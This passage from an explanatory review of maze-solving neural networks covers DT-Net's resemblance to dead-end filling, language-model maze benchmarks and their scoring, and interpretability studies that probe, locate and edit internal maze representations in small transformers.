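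They also had trouble with positions, even though they used rotary encoding. When they stored the encodings as 16-bit numbers, their multi-step model got only 40% of 30 × 30 mazes right. Its paths followed roughly the right route but skipped some cells and repeated others. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the score to 93.8%, which showed that the problem was rounding. They might otherwise have mistaken it for a failure to plan.

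In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, including Ivanitskiy, studied networks that solve mazes as images. These networks apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can run longer on a harder maze. DT-Net, which another group had trained only on 5 × 5 mazes, solved every test maze up to 50 × 50 when given 3,000 repetitions.

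DT-Net did worse when the mazes changed in ways other than size, which weakens the evidence that it learned a general algorithm. In the training mazes, the start was always a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues used maze-dataset to allow other starts, DT-Net's accuracy on 5 × 5 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. When they added loops, accuracy dropped sharply, and more repetitions didn't help.

On mazes with loops, DT-Net left whole loops in its answers, as dead-end filling does. This method blocks off every dead end except the start and target, then any new dead ends this creates, until none are left. In the 3 × 3 example, blocking (0,2) leaves exactly the path. Loops have no dead ends, so they remain. Across 143,000 mazes, DT-Net gave the same output as dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, mistakes included. The match isn't complete because DT-Net can fail when the start has several open neighbours,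 which doesn't affect dead-end filling.

Dead-end filling solves every acyclic maze without considering future steps, so a perfect score on RDFS mazes, even very large ones, does not prove that a model searches in the team's sense. Mazes with loops are a better test. Adding a small number of loops to the training data improved accuracy overall, but the retrained networks became worse at larger mazes.

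### General-purpose language models

More recent studies have tested commercial language models without special training on mazes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, none of them a leading model today. They made 50 mazes of each size with maze-dataset and presented each one both as a list of connections and as a grid. When told to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of 5 × 5 mazes, 78% of 6 × 6 and 80% of 7 × 7 from the list. From the grid, it solved between 16% and 34%. The abstract gives the range for the list as 80 to 86%, which leaves out the 6 × 6 result. Li and colleagues concluded that such models depend on a particular format and have no robust internal model of space.

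The paper's "visual" grids are rows of text characters, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a maze as text and doesn't test vision. GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both. The paper's sample grid has no legal solution because walls fill both squares next to the end, though this may just be a mistake in the illustration.

The scoring is also unfair because Li and colleagues accepted only the stored answer, even when another path was equally short. Such ties are possible because they opened extra connections with *p* = 0.2. This adds an average of about 3 loops to a 5 × 5 maze and 13 to a 9 × 9 maze, so the problem probably affects larger mazes more. Some of Gemini's fall from 86% to 42% between those sizes may therefore come from the scoring. The scoring is less likely to explain the gap between list and grid, because both formats described the same mazes. *Loopholing All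 the Way* (2026), a study of a different family of language models, avoids the problem by accepting any shortest path.

Mazes without loops also avoid it. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) used only acyclic mazes, and GPT-4o and two other older models still solved almost none at 10 × 10. In 59% of failures the first error involved a wrong choice at a junction, and in 39% it involved misreading which neighbouring cells were open. When a simple program walked the corridors and asked the model only at junctions, GPT-4o's success rate rose by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes. This suggests that GPT-4o could often choose correctly when asked about one junction at a time but could not combine those choices into a whole path.

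Newer models do far better. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, accepted any of up to 50 shortest paths and found that GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes from images. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 31 from images but 90 from text grids, so text grids are not an obstacle for language models in general. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, reported that GPT-6.1 solved 89% of mazes from images and 82% from text in a single answer, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98% from images and 99% from text. They replayed the moves and accepted any legal route within a limit, which is more lenient than requiring a shortest path.

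These mazes were fairly simple. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested three models that moved step by step through mazes, some with distractors or gates that open with a switch. The models succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts, all in mazes without distractors or gates.

The strong models also solve mazes in a way the small transformers cannot. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of Rodríguez Salgado's 100 mazes with extra reasoning and 15 without it. Where the reasoning was visible, as with the Claude models, the model copied the maze out as a grid, tried a route, and went back to try another when it hit a wall. This is search in the project's sense, carried out in writing. A model like jirpy or Stan has to write the path straight away, so any search it does must happen inside its layers.

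## Finding the maze inside the model

To find out how the models solve mazes, the team looked for the maze inside the network. In 2023 Ivanitskiy and colleagues showed that they could read most of a maze from the internal state of one model, jirpy. In 2024 Spies and colleagues found where two later models, Stan and Terry, store individual maze connections, and changed the models' paths by editing those stored connections. In both studies, the team knew every wall of every maze, so they could check whatever they read from the network, and they knew from the fixed token format where in the sequence to look. Such an advantage is rare in research on language models.

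### Reading the walls from one token

Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that starts as a fixed code for that token. Every layer adds something to the vector, and the model makes its prediction from the final version. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In jirpy it has 256 numbers per token, none of them labeled with a meaning.

A linear probe tests whether such a vector contains a particular fact. The probe is a second vector of the same length. Multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products gives a score, and training adjusts the probe until the score separates the cases where the fact is true from those where it is false. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained one probe for each layer *l*, cell (*x*, *y*) and direction, and counted a wall as present if

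*R*ₗ(*t*) · *p*ₗ(*x*, *y*, direction) > 0.5,

where *R*ₗ(*t*) is the residual stream of token *t* at layer *l*. A 6 × 6 maze needs 144 probes per layer, four for each cell. The stored maze supplied the right answer for each of them.

They chose PATH_START, the marker that opens the path, as *t*. In this kind of transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. PATH_START is the last token of the prompt, so the whole maze, the start and the target are available to it. It is also the same token in every maze, so its initial vector holds nothing about any particular maze. Any information about the maze that the probes find at its position must have come from earlier tokens through the model's layers.

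Probes on Jirpy were most accurate at layer 2 of 12 and became less accurate in later layers. The team also probed many other models. Among those with probe accuracy above 90%, accuracy was highest at layer 2 in four out of five models and at layer 3 in the rest. In models that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy never passed 80%.

These percentages slightly overstate how well the probes recover the maze, because the outer walls are always there. On a 6 × 6 maze, 24 of the 144 probes can score perfectly by always answering "wall". An acyclic maze of that size has 35 of its 60 internal connections open, so someone who had never seen the maze could get about 65% by answering "wall" around the outside and "open" everywhere else. An overall score of 90% is far better than guessing, and corresponds to 88% on the internal walls, or about seven mistakes in 60 places.

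The same method found no clear map in hallway, which was trained only on mazes without forks and may not have needed to collect the whole layout in one place. In the wider comparison, the probes could recover the maze from the very best models. More surprisingly, they could not recover it from some other models that also solved mazes with forks well. Those models may have worked without a full map, or they may have stored it at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

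Probe accuracy and performance on new mazes improved most during the same periods of jirpy's training. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map helps produce the path. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it, and two abilities can improve together without one causing the other.

### Cell embeddings and the adjacency head

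The team also found spatial structure in the embeddings, the fixed codes that represent tokens as they enter the network. After training, nearby cells on the grid tended to have similar embeddings, most likely because the model had seen them together in connections. Since a token's embedding is the same in every maze, the embeddings can represent the grid but not the walls of a particular maze.

The model needs its attention heads to take the walls into account. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current token. To find the important heads in hallway, Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how much each one directly raised the score of the correct next token. One head in the last layer stood out. While the model was following a path, this head put most of its weight on neighbors of the current cell that weren't blocked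 by a wall, so the team named it an adjacency head.

The researchers checked the attention head against the known layout of 200 mazes. Some of its weight went to cells three, five or more steps away by the legal route, always an odd number. If the maze is coloured like a chessboard, neighbouring cells have opposite colours and every step changes colour, so the legal route to a neighbour behind a wall always has an odd number of steps. The head therefore seems to favour open neighbours strongly while giving some weight to neighbours behind walls.

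An adjacency head could supply the candidates for the next step, but something else would have to choose between them at a fork. The team examined this head in hallway, the model without a readable map, so nobody has shown that the map and the head work together in one network. They had not yet tried disabling the head to see whether the paths got worse. The published workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), describes the evidence for adjacency heads as preliminary.

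### Connections stored at semicolons

Spies and colleagues tried to supply the missing causal evidence. They released their study in December 2024, revised it in March 2025, and presented it as a poster at a workshop on world models at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Their definition of a world model comes from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who require representations to be "structure-preserving" and "causally efficacious". For a maze, the model's internal state has to match the maze's connections, and changing that state has to change the path it produces accordingly.

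The researchers began with the attention heads in the first layer. The two cells of a connection always come one and three places before its semicolon. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads, and all four of Terry's, focus on those places. These heads appear to copy both cells of each connection to its semicolon, where later layers can use them together.

One of Stan's heads mostly copies cells of one chessboard colour, another mostly copies cells of the other colour, and the third sometimes copies them in place of the second. Every connection joins two cells of opposite colours, so the heads cover both cells in whichever order the list gives them. One odd flaw is that after about the hundredth token, the heads look five and seven places back instead, where the previous connection's cells are.

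Next, the team looked for the stored connections themselves. A network can pack more facts into a vector than the vector has numbers by letting the facts overlap, which makes them hard to separate. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It converts the vector into a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry is called a feature. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't specify what the autoencoder should look for.

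Stan and Terry represent each token with 512 numbers in the residual stream. The autoencoders had four times as many features, and typically 20 to 30 were active at once. When the team replaced the residual stream after the first layer with the autoencoders' reconstruction, the models' average prediction error did not change, so the features seem to include all the information the models needed from that point.

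To match features to connections, the team first compared mazes with and without a given connection. This often failed because adding a connection can also change the path, which changes other features. The team then trained a decision tree for each connection. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about how active particular features are at a semicolon. They trained each tree on 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without, which they could label automatically from the token sequence.

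One feature was almost always enough to identify a connection in Terry, while Stan used both a general feature that appeared for every connection and a feature specific to each one. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit connections with probes had failed in models with learned positional encoding, such as Stan. A probe supplies a single direction, and pushing the vector along it would disturb the general feature too. They also suspect that the positional encoding causes Stan to use two features, but they compared only one model of each kind, and Stan and Terry also have different numbers of heads.

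The heads and the features turned out to reflect the same mechanism. When the team replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average output for mazes without the connection, the matching feature changed. In Stan, these changes also followed the chessboard division.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes further conditions for a world model. The model must compute the representation itself, rather than receive it in a form that a simple function of the input could extract, and the representation should not be a trivial by-product of the required output. The connection features meet these conditions, but they meet the first only narrowly, because the input already lists every connection and the first layer only combines two nearby tokens. The result looks more like a tidied copy of that list, spread over many semicolon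 tokens, than a single representation of the maze. The representation at jirpy's PATH_START token is closer to that, but nobody has shown that jirpy uses it.

### Switching a connection on

The clearest test of cause and effect is to add a connection that the input does not contain. In one example, the team gave Terry a maze with a wall between (1,2) and (1,3). With the rebuilt residual stream in place, Terry gave the correct path. The team then left the input text unchanged but switched on, at every semicolon, feature 250, which stands for a connection between those two cells. They set it to the highest value they had seen it take in a small sample of mazes. Terry then gave the path that would be correct if the wall were gone.

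The team could also solve the altered maze, so they knew in advance which path to expect. In the 3 × 3 maze used earlier, opening the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) should shorten the path from eight cells to two. The new correct path shows that later layers treat the feature as a connection, whereas a garbled path would show only that the edit had damaged the model.

Spies and colleagues ran 200 such examples for each connection and scored those the model had originally gotten right. They also tested the reverse edit, setting a feature to zero to remove a connection. Adding connections worked better than removing them, so they suggested that the models rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it does not.

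The difference may be partly due to the method. Adding a connection puts a strong signal at every semicolon in the list, whereas removing one turns off a feature that was active at only one semicolon. After a removal, the two cells are also still next to each other in the input, where later heads might detect them. The size of the signal also matters, since a fixed value of 10 generally worked less well than each feature's own maximum.

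Switching on Stan's connection-specific features produced the right path in 35% of cases, and every removal failed. However, the removal tests started from mazes with one more connection than usual, and Stan cannot handle lists longer than those in its training. It was already failing before the team removed anything, so only Terry's results support an asymmetry.

The 35% is more interesting because it shows that Stan can sometimes use an extra connection when the team adds it internally, without lengthening the input. So at least part of Stan's trouble with larger mazes comes from token positions, not the number of connections.

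### A map is not a search procedure

The interventions show that later layers use the stored connections, but every method of solving a maze has to use them, including search, dead-end filling and a crude rule that takes whichever open step leads towards the target. Adding a connection to an acyclic maze creates a loop, and dead-end filling would leave both routes around it. Terry took the new shortest path, which is slight evidence against dead-end filling, but the crude rule would often take a new shortcut too.

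A model can use an accurate internal map without searching. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had concluded from its illegal turns that its street map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found that it represented intersections and streets accurately, and when they edited its internal representation of its position, it moved as if it were at the new intersection. The model chose between legal turns using a separate "goal compass", which encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the model had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

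The illegal turns mostly happened when the model lost track of its position, not because its map was wrong. Jirpy's paths through walls on 7 × 7 mazes might have a similar cause, so they don't prove that it lacked a map. A compass would be a poor guide in a winding maze, and Stan and Terry solve about 95% of theirs, so they probably use something better. Neither maze study identified what it is.

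*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trained six-layer transformer, about the size of hallway, finds the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. The model solved 99.7% of new trees. Its first layer stores both ends of each connection at one token, much as Stan and Terry do. The later layers then work backwards from the goal, each moving from the current node to its parent. The paper calls this backward chaining.

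To test the explanation, they swapped each head's output for its output on a different tree that had the same node at that point in the chain. If they were right about what the head did, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept nearly all its performance. On longer paths, the model also builds partial chains at tokens it no longer needs and joins them. When that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that favours child nodes that have children of their own.

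This is search in the project's sense, but an easy kind, because each node in the tree has only one parent and working backwards never involves a choice. A maze has forks in both directions, so a model starting from the target would have to follow several branches or rule some out.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) describes a method that can handle branches. Its small transformers stored, for every node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next. Six layers could in principle cover 64 steps, more than the 35 steps of the longest possible path in a 6 × 6 maze. However, these models had an advantage over Stan and Terry because information could also flow from later tokens to earlier ones.

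The models learned this method only from carefully chosen data. Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further, so the researchers had to build training graphs that made shortcuts useless. Even then, training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and larger models did not help. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for a simplified transformer. It learns the general algorithm from graphs small enough for its layers to handle, but from larger graphs it learns a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. RDFS, which generated the training mazes for Stan and Terry, was not designed to rule out shortcuts.

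*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead models learn to look when every training problem is equally deep. In its task, several equally long branches lead from one node, so nothing near the start shows which branch holds the target. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but not four. Its attention ran backwards from the target, as in Brinkmann's model. GPT-5.4, shown a few examples and not allowed to write out its reasoning, reached seven steps. Saparov's models learned to look much further ahead when trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Ordinary maze data offers such a mixture because its paths vary in length.

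Researchers have come closer to observing a network plan in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They probed the network for its future moves, whereas the maze team probed for walls. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how the network extends its plan. That network runs the same layers repeatedly, as DT-Net does, so the mechanism may not carry over to a transformer.

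A method other than search can also work with almost the same map as Terry's. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes. These models, too, store each connection at the separator token that follows it. They place connections that are close in the graph near each other in an internal space, and then appear to choose the available connection nearest to the target. Cohen and colleagues wrote this rule as an ordinary program that never looks ahead along a path. It solved 99.3% of the test problems, almost exactly the model's score.
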